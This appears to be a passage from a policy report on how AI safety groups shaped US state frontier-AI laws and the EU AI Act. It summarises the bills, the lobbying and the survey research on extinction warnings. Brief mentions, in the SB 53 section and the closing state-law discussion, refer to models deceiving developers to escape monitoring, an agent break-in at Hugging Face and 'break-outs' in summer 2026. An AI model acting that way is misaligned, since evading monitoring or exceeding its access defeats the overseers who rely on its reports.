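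Williams's other complaint, about handing over the future, has some support from within the safety field. AI Impacts' *The Broader Fossil Fuel Community* observes that safety researchers and the people building AI share the long-term goal of a technological utopia and see AI as the best tool for reaching it. However, someone can want AI to cure diseases without wanting it to govern people.

At least part of the movement opposes the industry despite these ties. The Center for AI Safety led a public statement against Anthropic the day before Williams's article appeared. The criticism applies best to groups that depend on donors with AI shares. Those groups could answer it by publishing findings that lower the value of the shares.

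### Whether fear of extinction crowds out other worries

Timnit Gebru (2022) linked the complaints about speed and present harms in *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of ‘AI Safety’*, writing that the movement was driving AI research and "creating a race to proliferate harmful systems". The following year the editors of *Nature* urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow’s AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", in an editorial that *Big bang, low bar* discusses. They feared that such talk would encourage nations to race and let a few technology executives dominate the debate.

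Part of this dispute is about money. AlgorithmWatch, a group that studies the social effects of automated decisions, points out that Open Philanthropy has directed $336 million to research on alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. That is a large sum for a small field, but it took money from work on biased algorithms only if the donors would otherwise have funded that work, and Open Philanthropy's other main causes were global health and farm animals.

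*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested whether warnings of catastrophe make people care less about present harms. Its three online experiments in 2024 had 10,800 participants: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Hoes and Gilardi assigned people to read five headlines and opening passages about AI's existential risks, its immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or its benefits. A control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the texts would differ in subject but not in style.

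The table gives the average effect of reading about existential risks. An asterisk marks results that were still statistically significant at the 5% level after the authors adjusted for the number of tests. They had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and without the adjustment, three or four would look significant by chance even if the headlines had no effect.

| What participants rated | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
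|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1–10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The headlines made people somewhat more worried about existential harm, and most of the results for immediate harm were in the same direction. In every group of the third study, participants thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harm than existential harm, and more likely to do so.

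Only the fall of 0.42 in the second study supports the critics, and it narrowly missed statistical significance after adjustment (*p* = 0.051). There was no such fall in the larger third study. The published figures imply that the effect in the third study was plausibly between roughly −0.2 and +0.4, so a fall as large as 0.42 is unlikely, but a small one is possible.

Swoboda and colleagues, writing as philosophers, reconstruct the critics' argument. Its first premise is that talk of extinction has four effects: it increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates, helps companies frame those debates around the future, and leads politicians to legislate for future systems. A second premise is that these effects distract from present harms. The philosophers ask whether each effect exists, whether talk of extinction caused it, and whether it would distract anyone.

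They conclude that the argument is largely unsupported. Executives have long dominated policy debates in other industries, and tobacco and energy companies usually played down the dangers of their products. They also deny that more attention to one risk always means less for another. But they accept that some distraction is possible. A regulator mainly worried about bias might require developers to clean their training data, while one mainly worried about extinction might consider that useless.

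California's governor signed several bills on deepfakes and other fake content in 2024 and vetoed one on catastrophic risk. President Biden's executive order on AI also dealt with bias, fraud and job losses. These examples refute the claim that politicians stopped dealing with present harms, but they can't show whether politicians would have done more about those harms if nobody had mentioned extinction.

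The survey experiments can't settle that either. They measured what members of the public thought after reading five headlines, and participants could rate both kinds of risk highly, whereas legislators have to divide limited time between them. Suppose a committee has ten days for hearings on AI and moves four of them from biased hiring software to extinction. Every member might still tell a survey that both problems are very serious. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes a similar point, that the experiments count against the simple theory that individuals get distracted, but leave open what happens to institutional agendas, funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

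A better test would compare hearings, bills and agency budgets before and after the extinction statement of May 2023. The results would still be hard to interpret, because ChatGPT had come out six months earlier and made legislators more interested in every kind of AI risk. Warnings about extinction may have had a similar effect, for example by persuading a committee to hold 15 days of hearings on AI instead of ten.

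## How far safety groups shaped US state laws

The claim that the safety movement shaped law is easiest to test in the American states. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on catastrophic risks from frontier models, and California's governor vetoed an earlier bill. Public records show who proposed most of these bills, who opposed them and what legislators cut. Safety groups helped write the vetoed bill. The later laws kept most of its disclosure and reporting requirements but few of its powers to stop or punish a developer.

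### SB 1047 and its sponsors

In California, a bill's "author" is a legislator, and its "sponsors" are usually outside groups that propose it, help draft it and campaign for it. SB 1047's author was Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) listed its sponsors as Encode Justice, Economic Security California Action, and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which lobbies for the Center for AI Safety's aims.

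Unlike the other two, Economic Security California Action comes from outside the safety movement. It is a progressive non-profit that wants AI's benefits to be widely shared. According to Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander's blog, it came up with CalCompute, a public computing cluster for academics and start-ups. The blog credits the three sponsors with many of the bill's specifics. It also says that Wiener had attended "AI salons" in San Francisco, and that an ex-girlfriend of Alexander's had explained AI risk to Wiener in person. This account comes largely from anonymous supporters of the bill, but it agrees with the official list of sponsors, so the movement's role in SB 1047 is relatively clear.

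Of about 40 organisations that had registered support for SB 1047 by June 2024, many were safety groups or small AI companies, and only one was a trade union. The opponents were mostly trade associations, including the California Chamber of Commerce and the Flasher Barricade Association, which represents traffic-control firms. *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), a September statement from the bill's sponsors, also lists the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Iron Workers, the state's federation of labour unions and more than 120 employees of frontier AI companies as supporters. Most of the unions therefore joined the campaign after others had written the bill.

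The June version of the bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations and costing over $100 million. Before training one, a developer would have to write a safety protocol, protect the model against theft and make sure it could shut the model down. Before releasing it, the developer would have to assess whether it could cause a "critical harm", such as mass casualties or a cyberattack on critical infrastructure that did at least $500 million of damage. The developer could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. The state attorney general could seek a penalty of up to 10% of the model's development cost, excluding labour, for a first violation and up to 30% for later ones.

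The Assembly committee made the bill stricter. It removed an exemption for developers who certified that their own models were harmless, and it made audits compulsory. From 2028, a developer would need a certificate from a state-accredited auditor before using or releasing a model. That would put the developer in much the same position as a drug company waiting for approval, so people who feared a licensing regime had some reason to, although the committee insisted that the bill did not create one.

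Critics also found faults in the drafting. The exemption had required developers to judge a model's dangers before training it, although only training could reveal them. Developers of open-weight models feared they would have to build in a kill switch for copies they no longer controlled, and the committee limited the shutdown duty to copies they still controlled.

A developer remained responsible for a copy that someone else altered, unless that person retrained it with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, which is 30% of the threshold for a covered model. The committee doubted that any developer could guarantee that a model would stay safe through that much retraining. OpenAI had reported that 50 to 100 examples were enough to begin changing a model's behaviour.

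### The August amendments

On 23 July 2024 Anthropic (2024) told the legislature that it would support SB 1047 only if Wiener changed it substantially. The company argued that nobody yet knew the best way to prevent an AI catastrophe, so officials who enforced detailed standards in advance might enforce the wrong ones. It wanted developers to choose their own safety plans, publish them, tell the truth about them, and share liability for any catastrophe that a poor plan helped cause.

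Wiener's August amendments moved a long way towards this. Nathan Calvin's *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, by a lawyer at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, lists the main changes:

- Wiener abolished the Frontier Model Division, a proposed new regulator, and gave its main tasks to an existing agency.
- The state could seek civil penalties only for violations that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety.
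- Developers would have to take "reasonable care" instead of giving "reasonable assurance" that their models were safe.
- Anyone who spent less than $10 million on retraining someone else's model would have no duties under the bill.
- Developers would publish their safety protocols, with redactions, instead of sending them only to the regulator.
- The bill no longer mentioned perjury or required uniform prices for access to models and computing power.

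Anthropic had asked for some version of each of these changes. It may not deserve all the credit, since several of the complaints were common and Calvin credits talks with industry, academics and open-source developers in general. Anthropic also failed to get some of what it wanted. The bill still required cloud companies to check the identity of customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model, gave developers 72 hours to report incidents when Anthropic wanted 15 days, and protected whistleblowers more broadly than the company wanted.

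The rule on retraining helped people who adapt open-weight models more than companies that release them. A start-up that spent $1 million adapting a Llama model would have no duties, but Meta could still face a claim if the altered model did great harm. The amendments limited this risk to Meta by making clear that its model must have caused or "materially enabled" the harm.

On 21 August Anthropic wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill was now halfway between the original and Anthropic's own proposal. The company wrote that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but said it was not certain and did not ask him to sign.

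OpenAI (2024) opposed SB 1047 in a letter dated the same day. It argued that weapons and national security were federal matters, that state regulators would compete with the federal government for scarce experts, and that engineers and entrepreneurs might leave California. It also said it supported several federal bills, including one to establish the government's AI Safety Institute in law. Meta, Google and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz also opposed SB 1047. Andrews reported in *California awaits fate of legislature-approved AI safety bill* that Mozilla, Hugging Face and the open research group EleutherAI complained of vague definitions and of computing thresholds that would go out of date.

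The cuts won over few legislators. The Senate had passed the stricter early version 32 to 1. In late August the Assembly passed the amended bill 49 to 15, and the Senate approved the changes 29 to 9.

### The veto

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, which Mowshowitz reprinted in full, he argued that the bill "could give the public a false sense of security" because it covered only the largest models. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, and that the bill took no account of whether a company used its system for sensitive decisions or in high-risk settings. He agreed that California shouldn't wait for a catastrophe, and that it might have to act without Congress.

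Mowshowitz didn't believe Newsom's explanation for the veto. Newsom had worried weeks earlier about a "chilling effect", and a bill that also covered small developers would have faced even more opposition. Astral Codex Ten blamed wealthy investors with ties to the governor, including Ron Conway, a major donor who had helped Newsom survive a recall campaign in 2021. Its evidence is mostly circumstantial. Conway apparently lobbied against the bill and Newsom owed him favours, but that doesn't show why Newsom vetoed it.

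Newsom's later conduct is better evidence of why he vetoed SB 1047. A year after the veto he signed SB 53, which also covers only the largest models and applies most of its duties to an even smaller group of companies. If his main objection to SB 1047 had been that it left out small models, he should have objected to SB 53 for the same reason. The two bills differ much more in what they require than in which models they cover, so he probably vetoed SB 1047 because of its audits, liability and power to block a release.

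Public opposition probably wasn't the reason for the veto. Astral Codex Ten reported a poll whose wording supporters and opponents had agreed on, in which Californians favoured the bill by 62% to 25%. Newsom was also willing to regulate AI. In the month before he vetoed the bill that mattered most to the safety movement, he signed more than a dozen other AI bills. The bills on his desk that September covered topics such as election deepfakes, sexual images of children, labels for AI-made content and doctors' review of decisions that AI tools had helped to make.

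### How an expert report became SB 53

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts to advise on rules for frontier models. Its leaders were Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court. Safety advocates had reason to worry, because Li had published an article opposing SB 1047 and founded a start-up with money from Andreessen Horowitz.

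The final report, published in June 2025, suited them better than they might have expected. It warned of growing evidence that AI could help people carry out hacking or biological attacks, and that developers could lose control of it. It also called for a policy of "trust but verify". Wiener had already introduced SB 53, a modest bill on whistleblowers and CalCompute, and the Senate had passed it 37 to 0 in May. In July he expanded it to include the report's ideas, according to Encode AI (2025), formerly Encode Justice. Encode and Economic Security California Action were sponsors again, and the third sponsor this time was the Secure AI Project, another safety group. Calvin, who had explained SB 1047's amendments for the Center for AI Safety, moved to Encode and kept working on state bills.

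The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses (2025) reproduced the sponsors' account of how SB 53 followed the report:

| Expert report's recommendation | SB 53's requirement |
|---|---|
| Developers should disclose the risks of their models and how they reduce them | Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it |
| The public should see the results of tests done before release | Large developers must publish summaries of their risk assessments with each new frontier model |
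| Developers should have to report harmful events, and users should be able to | Developers must report critical safety incidents, and members of the public may do so |
| Whistleblower protection should cover dangers that break no existing law | Some employees may report catastrophic risks to the authorities without retaliation |

The sponsors had an obvious interest in presenting the bill as the governor's own policy, and the report did not endorse any particular legislation, but the bill still closely matches the report. SB 1047 had already contained safety protocols, incident reports and whistleblower protection. Experts whom the governor trusted, including an opponent of SB 1047, then approved those ideas, which made it much easier for him to sign a law developed from a bill he had rejected.

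Legislators weakened SB 53 on 5 September, a week before the final votes. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) lists the changes and says they were meant to address opponents' concerns. Legislators removed a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030. They raised the revenue at which a company counts as a large developer from $100 million to $500 million, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and removed protections for contractors who report dangers. They took away the attorney general's power to change which developers the law covers, and let companies withhold from the public their assessments of models used only internally.

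Anthropic (2025) endorsed SB 53 three days later, though it still preferred a federal law. In August 2024 it had listed three lesser complaints that Wiener's amendments to the earlier bill had left unresolved, about the duties of cloud companies, the 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents and the broad whistleblower rules. SB 53 has no duties for cloud companies, a 15-day deadline and narrower whistleblower rules. On these points, the final law is closer to what Anthropic asked for in its letters than to the safety groups' 2024 bill, though the record does not show that Anthropic wrote these clauses, and other companies also wanted lighter rules.

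The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and other trade groups still opposed SB 53, or would not support it without further changes. Its supporters now included the University of California, the state Democratic Party and Common Sense Media, which campaigns on children's use of technology. The Assembly passed it 45 to 7 and the Senate 29 to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

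One of the less visible cuts, to incident reporting, may matter most. The June 2024 text of SB 1047 would have required developers to report incidents that clearly increased the risk of a critical harm, such as a model acting on its own in ways no user had requested. SB 53 requires them to report a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury. They must also report a model that deceives them to escape monitoring, but only outside tests designed to provoke such behaviour and only if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk. SB 1047's wording would probably have covered the break-in at Hugging Face. Nobody was hurt in that incident, so under SB 53 the duty to report it might depend on whether the agents had deceived OpenAI.

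### New York's RAISE Act

Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Alex Bores sponsored New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. Unlike California, New York doesn't list outside sponsors of bills, and the legislators' announcement, *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (New York State Senate, 2025), doesn't credit any outside group with the text. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported the bill, but their support doesn't show who drafted it.

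Whoever drafted New York's RAISE Act almost certainly worked from California's SB 1047, so the safety groups influenced its text at least indirectly. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 required a "safety and security protocol", aimed to prevent "critical harm", covered models that had used more than 10^26 operations and $100 million of computing power, and banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk. All of this was in SB 1047. The maximum fines of $10 million and $30 million also match SB 1047's penalties of 10% and 30% for a $100 million model.

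Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act on 19 December, only after legislators had agreed to rewrite it. She signed the amended version on 27 March 2026. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), a law firm's comparison of the texts, shows that legislators removed the annual independent audit, the ban on releasing dangerous models and the section on whistleblowers. They also cut the maximum fines by nine-tenths, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Much of the remaining text copies SB 53.

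The bill's sponsors blamed the changes on technology lobbyists and venture capitalists, who they said had spent millions trying to kill or weaken the bill. Andrews, in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, also traces the changes to industry pressure. An industry-funded super PAC targeted Bores's campaign for Congress as well. Much of the opposition faded once Hochul agreed to align the act with California's. Tech:NYC (2025), which represents New York City's technology companies, called the alignment "a positive step". OpenAI, which had argued in 2024 that states should leave frontier models to the federal government, now said that two similar state laws were good for policy overall.

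New York still went further than California. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if someone faces an imminent risk of death or serious injury. From January 2027, a large developer must file a statement of its owners and contacts and pay a fee to operate a frontier model in the state. This resembles a licence, but the developer doesn't have to prove that its model is safe. The fees will support a new office in the Department of Financial Services that can write further rules and consider "additional reporting or publication requirements". Because the office could add duties without a new vote in the legislature, opponents who expect light laws to grow heavier have reason to watch it.

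### Illinois and the return of audits

In Illinois, OpenAI and Anthropic backed competing proposals. OpenAI supported a bill, SB 3444. A critic named Weil told Fortune (2026) that it imposed a very weak requirement and in exchange gave developers "near total protection from liability" for extreme events. OpenAI replied that the bill would reduce the risk of serious harm while letting people and businesses use the technology. Anthropic backed a stricter proposal, which would also have required companies to report safety incidents involving children and publish plans to protect them, according to Capitol News Illinois.

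SB 315 came out of negotiations among the interested parties. Its Democratic sponsors, Mary Edly-Allen in the Senate and Daniel Didech in the House, modelled it on the laws in California and New York. Schweikert (2026) reported in *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances* that legislators wanted to create a "de facto" national standard "at the urging of industry lobbyists". Large companies had come to prefer a few matching state laws to many different ones.

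The bill nevertheless revived the idea of independent audits, which California and New York had dropped. From 2028, large developers must pay auditors to check each year that they are following their own safety frameworks. TechNet objected that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards. Didech replied that small specialist firms and the big accounting companies could do the work. The trade groups NetChoice and Chamber of Progress also opposed the bill.

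Safety advocates had some influence on the details. Capitol News Illinois' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* reports that the nonprofit Secure AI supported the audits, and that later amendments responded to concerns from Secure AI, Anthropic, Senate Republicans and the state's emergency agency. The amendments clarified who could conduct audits, what audits should cover and how auditors would protect company secrets. Legislators also delayed the audits by a year and added that the act gives private citizens no new way to sue.

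The Illinois Senate passed SB 315 by 52 to 5 and the House by 110 to 0. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026, making Illinois the first state to require such audits (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*).

Early versions of the bills in California, New York and Illinois included audit requirements. These survived only in Illinois, where OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill while it still contained them. Three states are too few to prove that company support was decisive, and Illinois also had a governor who promised to sign on the day the House voted. But the result fits the pattern in California and New York, where safety groups could get a strong duty into a bill but could not keep it there against a united industry.

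### What advocates asked for and what they got

The first two columns of the table show bills that legislatures passed but governors vetoed or had rewritten. They are a fair guide to what advocates wanted. The other three show the laws as they now stand.

| | SB 1047, August 2024 (vetoed) | RAISE Act, June 2025 (rewritten) | SB 53, California (2026) | RAISE Act, New York (2027) | SB 315, Illinois (2027–28) |
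|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who is covered** | Developers of models above 10^26 operations and $100m | Developers that spend over $100m on training frontier models | Developers above 10^26 operations; most duties only above $500m revenue | As California, for models developed or used in New York | Developers above a compute threshold and $500m revenue |
| **Safety framework** | Publish, follow and take reasonable care | Publish and follow | Publish and follow | Publish and follow | Publish and follow, from 2028 |
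| **Incident reports** | 72 hours | 72 hours | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are in danger | Required |
| **Independent audits** | Yes | Yes, every year | No | No | Yes, every year from 2028 |
| **Whistleblowers** | Employees and contractors | Employees and contractors | Employees who work on safety risks | No special protection | Protected from 2027 |
| **Liability for a dangerous release** | State can sue; release banned if risk is unreasonable | Release banned if risk is unreasonable | No release ban | No release ban | No new private lawsuits |
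| **Maximum penalty** | 10% of training cost, then 30% | $10m, then $30m | $1m per violation | $1m, then $3m | $1m, then $3m |

Penalties fell most for the biggest models. If a developer spent $1 billion on the computing power to train a model, a first violation could have cost it up to $100 million under SB 1047, but the maximum under SB 53 is $1 million. That is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue, the smallest to which SB 53's main duties apply. SB 53 is easier to enforce in one respect, though. After the August amendments, SB 1047's civil penalties would have applied only if a violation had caused harm or an imminent threat. Under SB 53, California can now fine a large developer for failing to publish its framework or for breaking it, even if no harm results.

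Advocates therefore got a legal duty, absent in 2023, for the largest companies to keep their published safety promises. But each company writes its own promises and, under SB 53, can change them at any time if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The Illinois audits may catch a company that breaks its own framework, but a company with an undemanding framework can pass every year.

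These laws give little support to the idea that safety groups helped big companies shut out small ones. Chamber of Progress argued in 2024 that SB 1047 would entrench the largest developers. The enacted laws reserve their main duties for companies with over $500 million in revenue, so a start-up could train a frontier model and have to give California little more than a basic report on the model and notice of serious incidents. Large companies did influence the texts, but the changes lobbyists won mostly lightened the companies' own duties.

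### Colorado and the other thousand bills

State legislators introduced over 1,000 AI bills in 2025 and enacted more than 100. Most dealt with deepfakes, chatbots, hiring or other consumer matters. In one weekly update, MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* reported new deepfake laws in Rhode Island, Connecticut and Pennsylvania alongside SB 53's return. New York passed rules on chatbots and synthetic media in the same year as the RAISE Act, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026).

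Legislators had many reasons to pass such laws that were unrelated to fears of superintelligence. Pupils had made fake nude images of their classmates, a robocall had imitated President Biden's voice before the New Hampshire primary in 2024, and parents blamed chatbots for their children's suicides. Some safety groups worked on these issues too. Encode and the Future of Life Institute, for example, joined a campaign against deepfakes in 2024. They were part of a much larger group that included actors, women's organisations and child-safety campaigners, so they can claim only a little of the credit.

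Colorado's AI Act of 2024, the law that opponents of state regulation cite most often, did not come from the safety movement. Its main author was Robert Rodriguez, the Democratic majority leader of the state Senate. He had worked with James Maroney, a Connecticut senator who was promoting a similar bill, and with legislators from other states in a group that the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank with corporate funders, helped to convene. The act required developers and users of AI systems to take reasonable care that the systems did not discriminate in decisions about jobs, housing, loans, health care and similar matters. It had no training-compute threshold and did not deal with pandemics or loss of control.

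Governor Jared Polis signed the act but publicly expressed reservations and asked legislators to improve it before it took effect. After businesses complained about its cost, legislators postponed it from February to June 2026. In May 2026 they replaced it with a narrower law that relies more on telling people when an automated system has influenced an important decision about them. The new law is due to take effect in January 2027.

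Colorado's act would have affected far more companies than SB 53 does. A regional bank that used software to screen loan applications could have had duties under it, even if the bank had never trained a model. Critics who say state AI rules burden ordinary businesses are usually describing laws like Colorado's. They can't fairly blame such laws on the safety movement, or on Anthropic, as David Sacks did.

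### How much the movement can claim

SB 53 and the RAISE Act make up less than 2% of the state AI laws enacted in 2025. Even if safety groups deserved full credit for both, and for SB 315 the following year, legislators would have passed nearly all the other state AI laws without them.

The movement has had a large influence on state laws about catastrophic risk, which is a small field. Safety groups sponsored both California bills, SB 1047 and SB 53. The fight over SB 1047 led Newsom to appoint his experts, and their report supplied the case for SB 53. New York's legislators borrowed from SB 1047 and then copied SB 53, and Illinois built on both states' laws. If safety groups had never proposed SB 1047, California would probably not have had a frontier law by 2026, and the other two states would have had no model to copy. They might have acted later anyway, especially after the break-outs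 of summer 2026. The movement most likely caused such laws to pass earlier and determined what form they took.

Safety groups had much less control over what the laws contained than over what legislators debated. The duties that survived were mostly ones that leading companies already accepted in principle, such as publishing a safety framework. SB 1047's sponsors wanted the state to be able to keep an unreasonably dangerous model off the market, but none of the three laws allows that. On this evidence, safety groups did not capture state lawmaking, because governors and companies had more say over the result.

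## How far safety groups shaped European rules

Safety groups proposed the first frontier bill in California themselves, but in Europe they had to change a law that officials had already designed for other purposes. The European Union's AI Act now has a chapter on general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. Developers of the most powerful ones must guard against loss of control, cyberattacks and help with biological or nuclear weapons, all long-standing concerns of the safety movement. Safety groups campaigned early for duties on such models, but they had allies outside the movement and got much lighter duties than they requested.

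### A law about uses of AI

The European Commission, which proposes EU laws, published its draft AI Act in April 2021. The draft banned a few uses of AI, such as social scoring, and set strict requirements for "high-risk" uses, such as sorting job applications. *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) notes that the Commission adapted the draft's conformity assessments from product safety law. In these assessments, the manufacturer or an outside body checks that a product meets legal requirements before it goes on sale.

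This design depended on knowing what a system was for. OpenAI's GPT-3 could write advertisements, answer customers or screen job applicants, so it had no obvious place in the draft. Boine and Rolnick (2023), in *General Purpose AI systems in the AI Act*, compared later attempts to include such systems to fitting a square peg into a round hole. According to the Mozilla Foundation's *AI experts say GPAI poses serious risk*, the Commission's draft effectively exempted the developers of these systems from several requirements. A small Spanish firm that built a hiring tool on GPT-3 would have had to prove that the tool met the rules, although only OpenAI knew how it had trained the model.

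### Duties that came before ChatGPT

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), which organised the 2015 and 2023 open letters, commented on the Commission's plans before the draft AI Act appeared. In August 2021, FLI asked legislators in its *FLI Position Paper on the EU AI Act* to take account of AI's future risks as well as its present ones. Cambridge researchers on existential risk, including Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, welcomed the draft that month in their *Submission of Feedback to the European Commission’s Proposal for a Regulation* (Clarke, Whittlestone and colleagues, 2021).

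The Council, where member states' governments negotiate, made the first change. In late 2021, under Slovenia's presidency, it added an article on general-purpose systems. The article mostly protected their developers, because it said that supplying such a system would not by itself make anyone subject to the Act. France took over the presidency in January 2022 and began to turn the exemption into a set of duties.

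The Future of Life Institute (FLI) joined a discussion that was already under way. Its paper *General Purpose AI and the AI Act* (May 2022) proposed three articles that would have made developers meet many of the requirements for high-risk systems and involve an outside body in checking each system before release. The paper warns of bias against Muslims, extremist content and leaked personal data, but never mentions extinction. It also argues that without these requirements, small European companies would bear the cost of checking American models. It credits much of this argument to ALLAI, a Dutch organisation that works on responsible AI. FLI also noted that Axel Voss, a German conservative in the European Parliament, had suggested a version of its definition, but did not claim he had taken the idea from FLI.

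Digital rights groups also wanted duties that would apply before release. In October 2022 ten civil society organisations, including EDRi and Access Now, argued for such duties in an FLI open letter, according to Open Future's *Future of Life Institute open letter for the inclusion of GPAI* (2022).

*Taxonomy to Regulation* (2024) records that the Council unanimously adopted its position in December 2022. The position proposed applying adapted versions of the high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems that customers might use in high-risk ways. OpenAI had released ChatGPT less than a week before the adoption, but governments had been negotiating the text for a year, so the release cannot explain it.

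### What OpenAI asked for

OpenAI was already worried about these duties in June 2022, when three of its staff met Commission officials in Brussels. According to the Commission's record of the meeting, which Perrigo obtained through freedom of information requests for *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (2023), the company feared that officials would treat general-purpose systems as high-risk by default. In September OpenAI sent officials a seven-page paper arguing that "by itself, GPT-3 is not a high-risk system", although customers could use it in high-risk ways. TIME published the article in June 2023, while Sam Altman was touring world capitals and calling for regulation.

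OpenAI got several of the changes it wanted. It had objected to an amendment that would have classed systems as high-risk if they generated text or images that people could mistake for human work, and Parliament left the amendment out of the text it approved in June 2023. OpenAI had also asked for exceptions for minor uses in education and employment, such as drafting exam questions for a teacher to edit. Daniel Leufer of Access Now told TIME that a later exemption "very much meets the wishes of OpenAI".

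Microsoft and Google had lobbied for similar changes, so OpenAI may not have caused all of them. But OpenAI's requests are specific enough to compare with the Act's text, which makes them some of the best evidence about who influenced it. OpenAI privately asked for less regulation, which doesn't support the theory that the leading companies wanted heavy regulation to shut out their rivals.

### ChatGPT and the Parliament

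The popularity of ChatGPT made the subject much more urgent for the European Parliament, which was still writing its position. In April 2023, weeks after FLI's pause letter, leading members of the Parliament published an open letter in response. They shared some of FLI's concerns but did not endorse its more alarmist statements. They called for a world summit and promised rules for powerful general-purpose models.

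Critics of the safety movement also pressed for rules on general-purpose AI. In a policy brief presented in the AI Now Institute's *GPAI is high risk, should not be excluded from EU AI Act*, Timnit Gebru and others argued that general-purpose AI carried serious risks and should not be exempt. Gebru regards talk of superintelligence as a distraction, but on this point she and the Future of Life Institute (FLI) wanted much the same from the EU.

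Parliament created a separate category for "foundation models", a change OpenAI told TIME it supported. Developers of these models would have to assess risks, prevent illegal content and disclose their use of copyrighted training material. The copyright duty mainly served European publishers, musicians and artists, whom members of Parliament wanted to protect for reasons that had little to do with catastrophic risk.

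### The objection of November 2023

Governments and Parliament then had to agree on one text. Spain, which held the Council presidency, proposed stricter duties for more powerful models. In November, France, Germany and Italy objected. Euractiv's *France, Germany, Italy push for ‘mandatory self-regulation’ for foundation models* (2023) described a leaked paper in which they asked for codes of conduct, initially without penalties. According to TechInformed, they argued that the danger comes from how people use AI, not from the models themselves. Agence Europe's *France, Germany and Italy unite to oppose rules on foundation models* reported that they would still have required developers to publish technical information about their models, including intended uses and the results of bias studies.

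The law firm Taylor Wessing (2023) blamed this change of course on pressure from the countries' own AI companies. Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany were both building foundation models. *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (2024) also lists large technology companies, the German open-source group LAION, and President Emmanuel Macron's open lobbying for Mistral among the influences on the Act.

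That July, FLI had responded to the fear that Europe would fall behind. In *FLI Position Paper*, Brakel and Uuk (2023) told negotiators that investment in computing power, data and talent, not regulation, would decide the future of AI development in Europe. The Commission proposed a compromise that kept the tiers but weakened the duties, and negotiators reached a deal in December.

### The 10^25 rule

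The final Act has two tiers of rules for developers of general-purpose models. All developers must give technical information to companies that build on their models, adopt a copyright policy and summarise their training material, with some exceptions for open models. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them, protect them against theft, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. *Regulatory Markets* (2023) explains that the law presumes a model belongs in the upper tier if its training took more than 10^25 operations.

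A common estimate of training compute is

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens,

where tokens are the words or parts of words in the training data. Meta trained its largest Llama 3.1 model, which has 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. That comes to 3.8 × 10^25 operations, almost four times the European threshold but less than half the American one. A developer can argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite its size, and the Commission can place smaller models in the upper tier or change the threshold without a new law.

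The table compares FLI's proposals of May 2022 with what the Act now requires.

| FLI's proposal | The final Act |
|---|---|
| Cover general-purpose AI by default | Yes, in a separate chapter |
| Meet the high-risk standards for accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and the other high-risk requirements as far as possible | No; developers have separate and mostly lighter duties |
| Assess foreseeable misuse and keep looking for new risks | Only for models with systemic risk |
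| Give safety information to companies that use the system | Partly; developers must describe what the model can and can't do |
| Register every system in an EU database | No; developers notify the Commission of models that reach the threshold |
| Involve an outside body in an assessment before release | No |

### Who moved the text

The effort to regulate general-purpose models began before ChatGPT's release, since OpenAI was already lobbying against strict duties five months earlier. FLI deserves only part of the credit, because digital rights groups wanted the same duties and ALLAI supplied some of FLI's arguments.

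The duties probably survived the objection of three of the EU's largest countries because of ChatGPT. Millions of voters had used it by then, and an AI law that ignored the technology would have looked absurd. Industry lobbying best explains why the duties are light. Social Europe's *Big Tech lobbying is derailing the AI Act* (2023) accused the largest companies of lobbying behind closed doors to leave advanced AI unregulated. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that tracks lobbying, found in the EU's public records that more than four-fifths of senior Commission officials' meetings on AI in 2023 were with industry. However, meetings are a poor measure of influence, and the largest companies failed to keep their models out of the Act.

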